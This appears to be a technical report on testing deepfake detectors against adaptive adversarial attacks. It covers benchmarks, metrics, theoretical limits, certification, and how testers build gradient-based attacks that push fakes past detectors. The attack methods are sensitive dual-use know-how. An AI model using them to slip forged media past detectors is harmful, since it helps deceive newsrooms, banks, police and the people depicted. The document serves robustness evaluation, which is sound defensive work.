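# Testing Deepfake Detectors Against Adaptive Attackers: Why Benchmark Accuracy Overstates Robustness

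## What a deepfake detector does and what its benchmark score measures

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording that an AI system has made or altered to give a believable false impression of a person or event. *DF40* (Yan, Yao et al., 2024) sorts fakes of faces into four families. Face swapping puts one person's face onto another person's head, and reenactment keeps the person but changes their expression, pose or lip movements. Entire face synthesis produces a face that belongs to no real person, and face editing changes a feature such as age. Voice cloning, roughly the audio equivalent of face swapping, produces speech in a particular person's voice.

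A deepfake detector is a program that takes a media file and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, estimating how likely the file is to be AI-made or AI-altered. Newsrooms, police forces and banks that verify customers remotely can use one. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, review these uses and recommend treating the score as one piece of evidence among several, alongside checks on where the file came from.

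Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are public collections of files of known origin, and the scores are often close to perfect. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) re-tested eleven published detectors, seven of which had an AUC of 0.99 or higher in their original papers. AUC, explained below, is a measure of ranking on which 1 is perfect. The meaning of such a score depends on how the detector was developed and which files were used to calculate the score.

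### How a detector learns, and what it picks up

Most detectors are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. For *FaceForensics++* (2019), Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues downloaded 1,000 videos from YouTube and made fake versions with four automatic face-manipulation tools. They used 720 videos for training, 140 for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, and 140 for the final test. Software tracked the face in each frame and cut out a region 1.3 times its size. The crop went into XceptionNet, a network already trained to sort everyday photographs into categories. The researchers replaced its last layer with a new one that has two outputs, real and fake, trained that layer alone, and then trained the whole network.

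This detector was right 99.41% of the time on uncompressed test frames from the three tools. The same type of network was right only 83.49% of the time when it received the whole frame instead of the face. In the same study, 143 people, mostly computer science students, were right 72% of the time.

The network learns whatever pattern happens to separate the real training files from the fake ones, because the training procedure doesn't specify what a forgery looks like. A new fake may not contain that pattern.

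Some of these patterns lie in the pixels. An image generator typically builds a large picture by enlarging a smaller internal grid, which leaves regularities between neighbouring pixels that differ from those in a camera image. They also appear in the picture's frequency spectrum, which describes an image as a mix of slow changes (a sky that darkens gradually) and fast ones (the weave of a jacket). *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent detectors. Several of them measure frequency patterns, one compares neighbouring pixels, and one combines pixel traces with information about what the picture depicts.

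Older face-swapping tools generate only the face and blend it into an existing frame, which leaves a faint seam. Detectors that specialised in finding this seam did very well on the face-swap datasets of their time. But newer tools such as SimSwap and FaceDancer generate the background together with the face, as Yan and colleagues point out, so they leave no seam to find.

Other detectors build on a large model trained for a more general task. CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, can turn any picture into a list of numbers. UnivFD, a widely used detector, applies a simple linear classifier to 768 such numbers from CLIP. The motive, according to *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), is that such a detector should depend less on the quirks of a single type of generator.

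Some detectors also need no training. Many image generators contain an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a small code and decodes it. It tends to reproduce the generator's own images more accurately than it reproduces photographs. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) studies three detectors that measure the error in this reconstruction and treat a low error as a sign of a fake.

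Video offers further cues, such as unnatural blinking, lips that do not match the voice, or skin without the tiny colour changes that a pulse causes. Gazis and colleagues warn that the pulse signal in particular fades under compression, poor lighting and low resolution.

### The usual benchmarks

The FaceForensics++ dataset has more than 1.8 million manipulated images from over 1,000 videos, made with four tools. Celeb-DF, built as a harder test, has 590 real celebrity videos and 5,639 higher-quality face swaps. Researchers commonly train detectors on FaceForensics++ and test them on Celeb-DF, but the two datasets cover only a narrow range of fakes. In response, Yan and colleagues built DF40, which contains the output of 40 techniques (10 for face swapping, 13 for reenactment, 12 for entire face synthesis and 5 for editing), including commercial products such as HeyGen and Midjourney.

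GenImage covers fully generated pictures of any subject, with 1.35 million images from eight generators. The D³ dataset combines 2.3 million real images from the web with 9.2 million from four text-to-image models.

### From a score to a verdict

A detector calls a file fake when its score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose it gives five real photographs the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and five fakes the scores 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. With the threshold at 0.5, it catches four of the five fakes (a detection rate of 80%) and wrongly flags one of the five photographs (a false-alarm rate of 20%). Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm, but the detector then catches only three fakes.

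AUC is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real file, so it does not depend on the threshold. The example has 25 pairs of one fake and one photograph, and the fake scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 22/25 = 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking gives 0.

Halving all ten scores leaves their order and the AUC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 then catches no fakes, because the highest fake score is 0.475. Real detectors can have a similar problem. In tests on *REALIS* (2026), a dataset of real and generated images, the detector LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 on one part of the data but caught only 12% of the fakes at the default threshold of 0.5, because almost all images, real and generated, scored below it.

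Choosing a better threshold is difficult because the result depends on the data used to set it. Von Stryk and Keuper ran UnivFD on 9,115 smartphone photographs, all of them real, so every flag was an error. They used two reference sets to set the threshold at the equal error rate, where the share of real files wrongly flagged equals the share of fakes missed. When the reference fakes came from an older type of generator, the detector flagged 0.2% of the phone photographs. When they came from a 2026 mix of modern AI images, it flagged 39.1%. At the threshold that gave 0.2%, however, UnivFD caught practically none of the modern fakes. Most of the phones date from before 2018, so the test doesn't show how detectors treat photographs from current phones, which process images far more heavily. *LADDER* (2026), a paper on detecting fake lip movements, contains a similar result for video. A threshold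 set to give 1% false alarms gave 20.8% on another dataset under light compression and 34.8% under heavy compression.

For this reason, the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is often more informative than AUC. On the modern images, none of the twelve detectors that von Stryk and Keuper tested (eleven published ones and a variant) caught more than 13.5% of the fakes at a 5% false-alarm rate, or more than 3.8% at a 1% rate.

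The share of a detector's flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of fakes among all the files it judges. If a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate judges 10,000 files, of which 100 are fake, it flags 90 fakes and 495 real files, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of real and fake files, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

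### Why a high score may not carry over

A benchmark score can fail to carry over because of new generators, because of ordinary post-processing, or because of a deliberate attack.

The best-known problem for detectors is fakes from new generators. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, most of them on a single family of DF40 fakes. The single-family detectors had a mean AUC of 0.931 on unseen images of their own family. The mean for all 60 detectors was 0.753 on fakes from all four families, and 0.626 when the underlying footage came from Celeb-DF instead of FaceForensics++. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) contains fakes that people encountered online in 2024. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower on it for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Such drops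 can occur without anyone attacking the detectors.

Post-processing is any change made to a file after its creation, such as the compression and resizing that social platforms apply to uploads. In tests by Rössler and colleagues, one detector correctly classified 99.41% of uncompressed frames, 97.53% after light video compression and 85.49% after heavy compression. The accuracy of a method built on hand-designed pixel statistics fell from 97.63% to 56.37%.

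In an attack, someone changes a file to make the detector fail. Such changes do far more damage than random noise of the same size. When Eddoubi and colleagues added noise to their test images, the AUC fell by 10% to 16% of its clean value, depending on the amount. Attack changes within the same limits lowered it by 65% to 87%, even though they were calculated without using the detector under test.

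It can be hard to tell what caused a published drop in accuracy. Shahjahan and colleagues report that the accuracy of FIRE, a recent detector, fell from 100% to 50% under an attack that adjusts the image generator and adds no noise to the finished picture. But the clean and attacked images came from different collections, so an unfamiliar generator may have caused some of the drop.

The rest of this report covers deliberate attacks and how they combine with post-processing, since platforms compress attacked files like any others.

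### Describing the attacker

The basic tool of such an attack is the adversarial example, a file changed slightly, by calculation, so that a classifier misjudges it. In symbols, take a file x with the true label y. The attacker looks for a changed file x′ such that the detector's verdict f(x′) differs from y while the distance d(x, x′) stays at or below a limit ε. With access to a neural network's internals, an attacker can compute for every pixel whether making it a little brighter or darker would lower the fake score. The attacker then moves all the pixels a small step in the helpful direction and repeats, without ever exceeding the limit. (Why a network that does well on the average file can do so badly on the worst one is a question for the theory.)

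Two attack results are comparable only if the attackers are, and four things describe an attacker.

An attacker usually tries to pass off a fake as real, but someone who wants to discredit a genuine recording may try to get it flagged as fake. Demchenko et al. and Mamede et al. altered only fakes, while Eddoubi et al. altered both real and fake images, aiming to have each kind misclassified.

Attackers' knowledge of a detector ranges from white-box access, where they have its full internals, to black-box access, where they don't and may have to prepare the change on a substitute detector. Some cases fall between the two. For example, a detector that measures reconstruction error has no secret classifier and uses an autoencoder that is often public, so an attacker who made the image with that autoencoder already has the detector's essential part.

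The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attacker may change an image. Without this limit the test would be meaningless, because anyone could defeat a detector by replacing the image with a grey square.

Finally, an attacker who receives a score after every attempt, and can discard the versions that fail and try again, is in a much stronger position than one who uploads one file and learns nothing. RAID is a fixed set of images prepared in advance, so it represents an attacker without feedback. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore treat failure on RAID as a strong sign that a detector is not robust, and good performance as an encouraging but inconclusive sign.

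### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers usually measure the allowed change with a norm, a single number for how much two images differ. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The ℓ2 norm squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any pixel.

| Change to the four pixels | New values | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
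| +4, 0, −3, 0 | 124, 80, 197, 40 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| +4, −4, +4, −4 | 124, 76, 204, 36 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0, +100 | 120, 80, 200, 140 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The last change is the smallest by the ℓ0 norm and by far the largest by the other two. Most detector tests use ℓ∞, with the budget given as a fraction. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. All 196,608 values in a 256 × 256 colour image may change at once.

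The norm of a perturbation only roughly indicates whether a person would notice it. Eddoubi and colleagues compared their attacked images with the originals using SSIM, a structural similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The average SSIM was 0.85 at a budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and they decline to call the changes imperceptible. Demchenko and colleagues measured an SSIM of about 0.96 at 3/255, where the AUC of the detectors they attacked was already close to 0.5. Results at 16/255 therefore apply to an attacker who accepts measurable damage to the image.

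Two of the detectors that Eddoubi and colleagues had retrained reached an AUC of 0.99 on unaltered images. After an attack with full access and a budget of 16/255, both had an AUC of 0.00.

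## What theory says about average and worst-case accuracy

Clean accuracy averages a detector's results over the test files as they are. Robust accuracy averages the worst result that an attacker could get from each file, and nothing in the definitions keeps the two figures close together. Take n test files x₁ to xₙ with true labels y₁ to yₙ, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then:

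clean accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σ min 1[f(x′) = yᵢ], where the minimum runs over every x′ with d(xᵢ, x′) ≤ ε

A file counts towards robust accuracy only if the detector classifies every permitted version of it correctly. The unchanged file is one of those versions, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, but it can be far lower. Suppose the last colour value is even in every fake in a benchmark, because of the software that saved them, and odd in every real photograph. A detector that checks only this value has a clean accuracy of 100%. Changing the value by one step changes the detector's answer, so its robust accuracy is 0% at a budget of 1/255. A useless detector that calls every file real has a clean accuracy of 50% on a balanced test set, and its robust accuracy is also 50% at any budget.

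Nobody can find the minimum by trying every permitted version of an image. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and at a budget of 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings, so the number of permitted versions has about 185,000 digits. Testers instead run particular attacks and count the files the detector still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower the measured accuracy.

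### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain how tiny changes to many values can reverse a verdict. A linear detector multiplies each of an image's n colour values by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who wants a lower score reduces every value with a positive weight by ε and raises every value with a negative weight by ε. Each change lowers the score, and together they lower it by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights.

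Random noise that adds or subtracts ε at each value with equal probability has an expected effect of zero on the score. If all weights have the same size, its typical effect (the standard deviation) is ε·m·√n. The aligned change is therefore √n times as strong, or about 388 times for a 224 × 224 colour image.

For example, if every weight has size 0.001 and a fake has a total of 3, the usual logistic formula gives it a score of 0.95. With a budget of 8/255, the aligned change lowers the total by 4.7 and the score to 0.15. Random noise typically moves the total by 0.012, and the score stays at 0.95. The factor of 388 between the two changes is the largest possible for this image size, because unequal weights reduce it. For equal weights, it doubles when the image's width and height double.

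Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on attacked ones. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which is much more than 8/255, but people can still read such digits. Training with random noise hardly helped a neural network resist the attack. Its error rate on attacked digits was 89.4% after ordinary training and 86.2% or 90.4% after training with noise, depending on the type of noise. Training on attacked digits lowered it to 17.9%.

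Deep networks are not linear, but many divide the space of possible images into regions and behave linearly within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its attacked version usually lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The linear argument therefore makes it plausible that an attacker can change the score a lot when an image has many values, but it can't be used to predict how far a particular network's score will move. In the noise comparison by Eddoubi and colleagues, the attack did several times as much damage as random noise, far less than 388 times.

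### How much real and fake files overlap

Another line of theory concerns how much real and fake files have in common, regardless of the detector's design. The usual measure is the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference, over all sets of files, between the probability that a real file is in the set and the probability that a fake is. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same file.

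The files that a detector flags are one such set. The detection rate can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. Plotting the highest possible detection rate against every false-alarm rate and taking the area under the line gives:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived this bound for text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, but it holds for any two kinds of file. If the total variation distance (TV) between real and fake files is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68, or catch more than 25% of fakes at a 5% false-alarm rate.

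The bound also implies that an AUC of 0.99 requires a TV of at least 0.86, so a near-perfect score is good evidence that the benchmark's real and fake files differ a great deal. That difference may still be as fragile as the odd and even values in the example above.

*The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor et al., 2025) proves that if a generator reproduces the distribution of real images exactly, no detector can be more accurate than always guessing the more common class. If 1% of images are fake, calling every image real is 99% accurate but catches no fakes. If the distributions differ, a detector may be able to do better.

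We don't know how close current generators are to that point, because nobody can calculate TV for photographs. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, found that the best accuracy among twenty detectors fell from 99.5% on generators from 2022 to 76% on those from 2026. The decline is consistent with a growing overlap. But on a balanced test, the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + TV/2, so 76% accuracy implies only that TV is at least about 0.52. A better detector might find differences that these twenty missed.

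Higher image resolution could raise clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy. Aczel and colleagues trained generators and detectors on one dataset of small medical images at three resolutions, and all the detectors reached very high accuracy at the largest, 128 × 128 pixels. Larger images gave the detectors more evidence, but according to the linear argument they also give an attacker more values to change.

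### The reply: judge many files together

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector can judge many files from one source, such as all the posts of a social media account. If the files are independent, the distance between n real files and n fakes is at least 1 − 2·exp(−n·TV²/2), where TV is the distance for a single file. This distance approaches 1 as n grows, and the number of files needed to reach a given distance grows in proportion to 1/TV².

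If TV is again 0.2, any detector's false-alarm rate and missed-fake rate add up to at least 0.8 on a single file. With 100 files from one source, the best possible detector brings the sum down to 0.27 or less, and with 200 files to 0.04 or less. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to images.

The reply is mathematically sound, but its conditions are hard to meet. It assumes the best possible detector, which compares the exact probability of the files under each source, and nobody knows those probabilities for real media. The files must also be independent, but the frames of one video aren't, because they share a face, a scene and a generator. Someone checking a single forged recording of a politician has one sample, however long the recording is.

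### The same limit with an attacker

The overlap bound applies to unedited fakes. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) extends it to fakes that an attacker has edited. A detector's "gap" is the average "real" score it gives to real photographs, minus the highest average "real" score an attacker can get for fakes through permitted edits. Yao proves that the largest gap any detector can have equals the smallest TV between the real photographs and any collection of fakes produced by permitted edits.

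For example, suppose an image is a single number. Photographs are 10 or 12 with equal probability, and fakes are 11 or 20 with equal probability. No fake has the same value as a photograph, so TV is 1 and a perfect detector exists. Now suppose an attacker can move each fake by at most 1. Fakes at 11 can become 10 or 12, matching photographs, but fakes at 20 remain far away. The smallest TV the attacker can achieve is 0.5, so no detector can have a gap above 0.5 against this attacker.

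A detector that calls every number below 15 real reaches this limit, because it accepts all photographs and at most half of the attacked fakes. A detector that has memorised 11 and 20 as the only fakes is also perfect on unaltered files, but the attacker can get every fake past it, so its gap is 0. The theorem's limit of 0.5 applies to both detectors, so they can be told apart only by testing each one. The limit for real photographs is unknown. Yao checked the theorem on a small artificial case, and the paper's experiments on images measure how particular detectors fail.

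Attacks also weaken the argument that collecting more files makes detection easier. If an attacker edits every fake, the relevant total variation distance (TV) is between real files and edited fakes. If that distance is 0, collecting more files doesn't help.

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, prove a related limit specifically for image detectors. They split a detector into earlier layers, which turn the image into a list of numbers (its features), and later layers, which give the verdict. They call the detector robust if random noise of size σ, added to the features, leaves the verdict unchanged with a probability of at least 1 − α. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between real and fake images, which is roughly how far one must move the features of the real images, on average, to make them match those of the fakes. For bell-shaped (Gaussian)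 noise and α close to 0, the limit is:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + ψ − ψ²/2, with ψ = erf(W / (2√2·σ))

Here erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. The formula replaces TV in the overlap bound with ψ because noise blurs both kinds of image until they overlap. With α = 1%, the full formula caps the AUC at about 0.83 if the noise is as large as W and at about 0.69 if it is twice W.

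Saberi and colleagues also trained detectors on faces from FaceForensics++ while adding different amounts of noise to the features. The detectors that tolerated more noise had a lower AUC, as the theorem predicts. But "robust" in this theorem refers to random noise inside the network, so the theorem doesn't show how accurate a detector remains when an attacker changes each pixel by up to 8/255.

### Certificates from randomized smoothing

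Random noise can also produce a guarantee against the worst case. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a "smoothed" one, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common verdict. If the original classifier gives that verdict on a share p of noisy copies, with p above 1/2, then no change with an ℓ2 norm below R can alter the smoothed verdict, where:

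R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 2.33 for p = 0.99, so R is about 0.58 when σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

The proof identifies the classifier whose share of noisy copies given the original verdict falls most under a change of size r, starting from a share p. That classifier is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the change, and its share after the change is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. In the example, a change of 0.25 lowers the share from 99% to about 91%, and the share does not fall to 50% until r = 0.58. Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least as high a share, so the guarantee covers any attack within the radius, including those not yet invented.

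However, this certified radius is small. An ℓ2 norm of 0.58 allows a change of one step (1/255) in about 22,000 of the 150,528 colour values. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by eight steps, which gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12, or 21 times the certified radius. Certifying a radius of 12 with p = 0.99 would require a σ of about 5, which is five times the whole range from black to white.

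A higher p would help only a little. Users have to estimate p by sampling, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) estimates that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 noisy copies per image. Even then, σ would have to be 3. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites a more general result that, for some types of noise, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image.

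Smoothing also costs clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues reported these figures for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories:

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one in the first column. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound.

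Deepfake detectors may well lose more accuracy than these classifiers did. A dog remains recognisable under heavy noise, but many detectors rely on faint patterns among neighbouring pixels, which noise of σ = 0.25 (about 64 of 255 steps) would probably mask. The original classifier must also handle noisy images, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply if it was not trained on them.

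### Attempts to certify deepfake detectors

Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, certify a fake-voice detector, but only against random changes. They applied each type of change to 300 recordings, up to 20,000 times per recording with random settings, and used the detector's scores to calculate an upper bound on the probability of a wrong verdict. The bound was below 5% for 99% of the recordings when the change was a filter that removes high frequencies, for 43% to 46% with background noise, and for 11% with simulated room echo. A recording can meet this 5% threshold even if one random version in 1,000 fools the detector, and an attacker needs only one such version.

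Kushnir and colleagues also calculated bounds for whole speech generators. The detector would mistake at most 14% of clips from Vosk for real speech, and at most 52% of clips from CosyVoice. After additional training on clips from the same generator, the bounds fell to 7% and 27%. The true error rates may be much lower, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a high bound reflects a weak detector or a loose bound.

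For images, *AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) describes a smoothed detector with a provable ℓ2 guarantee, but the detector relies on a watermark, a hidden signal deliberately added to the image, so it can't classify images without one.

Hashmi and colleagues certify real photographs instead of catching fakes. Their method tries to recreate a suspect image with each of several known generators. It certifies the image as authentic if every generator fails to reproduce it closely, and otherwise declines to judge. They set the threshold so that at most 1% of generated images receive a certificate, and set a stricter one using images they had attacked at a budget of 8/255. They measured the error rate only for the generators and attacks they tested, and they acknowledge that a stronger attack could exceed it.

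The method also becomes less useful as generators improve, which is the overlap problem in practice. Of 3,000 images from Reddit, a generator from 2022 failed to reproduce 1,116, but generators from 2024 failed to reproduce only 55 to 79.

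## How an adaptive test is built and scored

Certificates cover only small or random changes, so in practice testers estimate a detector's robust accuracy by attacking it. If the attack is weak, a fragile detector keeps most of its accuracy and looks robust. Testers reduce this risk with an adaptive attack, which they design for a specific detector after studying its final design and defences.

The method comes from research on ordinary image classifiers, where defences repeatedly failed when re-tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven looked robust only because they hid information that an attack needs, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The better of the other two, a form of adversarial training, still classified 47%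 of small photographs correctly at a budget of about 8/255. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) compiled such lessons into a checklist.

By 2020 the designers of nearly every new defence were running their own adaptive test on it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to break all thirteen defences they picked from leading conferences. In most cases they reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to that of an undefended one. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack from work on an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own defence.

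### Stating who the attacker is

A test starts from a written description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. Without one, nobody can refute a claim of robustness, because its author can always reply that a successful attack didn't count. The description also limits the tester. If a detector's designers claim robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255, a successful attack at 16/255 is useful information but doesn't refute the claim.

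Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep some secrets, but they must be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each image meets both conditions, but a fixed secret number added to every score does not, because an attacker can find it by comparing observed scores with expected ones. A detector that withstands an attacker with full access also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse isn't true.

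A detector should at least resist an attacker who is unaware of its defence. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) hardened five deepfake detectors by training them on attacked images, but prepared the test attacks on the original versions. Their results, reported in the section on hardened detectors, therefore apply to an attacker who did not respond to the hardening.

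### Attacking the whole system

Researchers usually test a network on prepared images of a fixed size, but an attacker edits a file. A video detector may find and crop the face in each frame, resize it, run the network on it, combine the frame scores and compare the result with a threshold. Tramèr and colleagues advise computing the attack through all of these steps where possible.

An attack that ignores resizing can waste its budget on changes that resizing removes. Suppose the system halves each frame's width and height by averaging every 2 × 2 block of pixels. Changing the four pixels in a block by +8, −8, +8 and −8 uses the full budget but has no effect, because the changes average to zero. Changing all four by +8 uses the same budget and raises the average by 8. Calculating the attack through the averaging step avoids the first pattern.

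Face cropping adds uncertainty for the attacker, because the face finder may place the crop a few pixels from the expected position. Mamede and colleagues describe an earlier study by Neekhara and others of four detection systems that found and prepared faces in different ways. To handle these differences, Neekhara's team calculated changes that would survive small shifts, resizing and added noise. The face finder may also find no face, so the test has to specify which verdict the system returns in that case.

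The tester should also save the attacked image as an ordinary file, since saving rounds the colour values and could undo part of the attack. When Eddoubi and colleagues saved their attacked images as PNGs, a lossless format, the AUC of nine detectors differed by at most 0.01 from that on the unrounded values. Formats that discard detail, such as JPEG, can have a larger effect (see the section on post-processing).

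Tramèr and colleagues found that often only one or two components of a complicated defence mattered, and that an attack aimed at those alone was simpler and stronger than one aimed at the whole defence.

### Choosing an objective

An attack is a search, and the tester has to choose the number that the search tries to lower, called the objective, L. The search also needs the gradient ∇L, which lists for every colour value how fast L rises as that value rises. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, repeats this update:

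xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, α is the step size, and sign(…) keeps only the direction of each slope. The clip function moves any value outside the budget back to the limit.

Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. Many reasonable-looking objectives are inconsistent. Suppose a detector labels a video fake if any frame scores above 0.5, and an attack minimizes the average frame score. If one version of a three-frame video scores 0.05, 0.05 and 0.60, and another scores 0.45 on every frame, the attack will select the first because its average is lower (0.23 against 0.45). But the detector flags the first version and misses the second. Even a perfect search would fail with this objective. Minimizing the highest frame score would be consistent.

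The threshold can cause a similar error. Mamede and colleagues set each detector's threshold on separate images before attacking it, and then used the margin

m(x) = logit(p(x)) − logit(τ), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

as the basis of the objective. Here p(x) is the fake score and τ is the threshold, so the detector calls the image fake when m is zero or more. With τ = 0.2, a fake that an attack has pushed down to 0.35 has a margin of 0.77. The detector still flags it, although a tester who assumed the usual threshold of 0.5 would count the attack as successful.

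Some defences reject images that show signs of tampering. Against many of these, Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered image of another class and changed the attacked image until both had nearly the same features at an inner layer of the network. The later layers then have little basis for treating the two images differently.

### When the gradient is missing or misleading

PGD fails if the gradient is zero, random or wrong, which researchers call gradient masking. Images that fool the detector still exist, but PGD can't find them, so the detector looks robust until someone uses another search method.

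If a detector first rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16, the values 100, 101, 102 and 103 all become 96. Tiny changes don't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But changing 100 to 105 changes the rounded value from 96 to 112. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can therefore change the value the network receives by 16, so the rounding has made the detector easier to fool.

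Athalye and colleagues solved this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation. A neural network's calculation runs forward from the image to the score, and the calculation of the gradient runs backward from the score to the image. The attack keeps the exact rounding in the forward direction, and replaces it with a smooth stand-in only in the backward direction. If g is the rounding step and f the rest of the detector, g(x) is close to x, so the simplest stand-in treats the rounding as if it did nothing:

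∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes works much worse or not at all, because the attack then targets a different detector from the one being tested.

JPEG compression includes a similar rounding step. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which is about images shown to AI agents and not deepfakes, tested compression on attacked web-shop pages. Accuracy was 40% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8% when the attacker calculated through it with this approximation.

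Randomness can mask gradients too. If a detector adds noise to an image or shifts it by a random amount, the gradient from a single run partly reflects the luck of that run. Expectation over transformation lowers the average score over many random settings t:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

E stands for the average over all settings, and t₁ to tₙ are n settings drawn at random at each step. Testers should then score the finished image on fresh random draws, since the attack may have adapted to the earlier ones. If the attack fails, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness at a single value. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty. The same averaging helps when the uncertainty lies outside the detector, as in the study by Neekhara's team. Mamede and colleagues also used it in one of their two attacks.

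A third cause is a long chain of computation, such as a defence that cleans the image in many rounds before classifying it. As the gradient passes back through the rounds, it can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. Athalye and colleagues avoid the chain by searching only among images that the cleaning would leave unchanged.

Testers can also attack a detector without using its gradients. Some attacks estimate the gradients from changes in the detector's score, and others use only its verdict. These attacks are usually slower and weaker than gradient-based ones. They still work on many detectors that mask gradients, but they often fail on randomised ones.

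### Running the attack long enough

An attack has converged when more steps no longer improve it. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate stays the same, and starting the search from several random points within the budget. For ordinary image classifiers at 8/255, attacks with full access generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but one defence required a million. Attacks that only query the classifier often need more than 100,000 queries. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so surviving a short run is weak evidence that a detector is robust.

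Serrano and colleagues ran PGD for four steps, the number needed to use up their budget of 9/255. This fooled the unprotected detectors almost every time (see the next section). But an attack that has used up its budget hasn't necessarily converged, because it can keep improving by changing which pixel values it raises and which it lowers.

Attacks through a substitute detector are an exception. Eddoubi and colleagues used ten steps because longer runs tend to exploit quirks of the substitutes that other detectors don't share. In their trials, using up to thirty steps changed the result by at most 4.6 percentage points.

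### Combining attacks

No single attack is the strongest against every detector, so a test should include several that work in different ways. It should also include attacks other than the one used to train the detector, because the detector may have learned to resist only that one.

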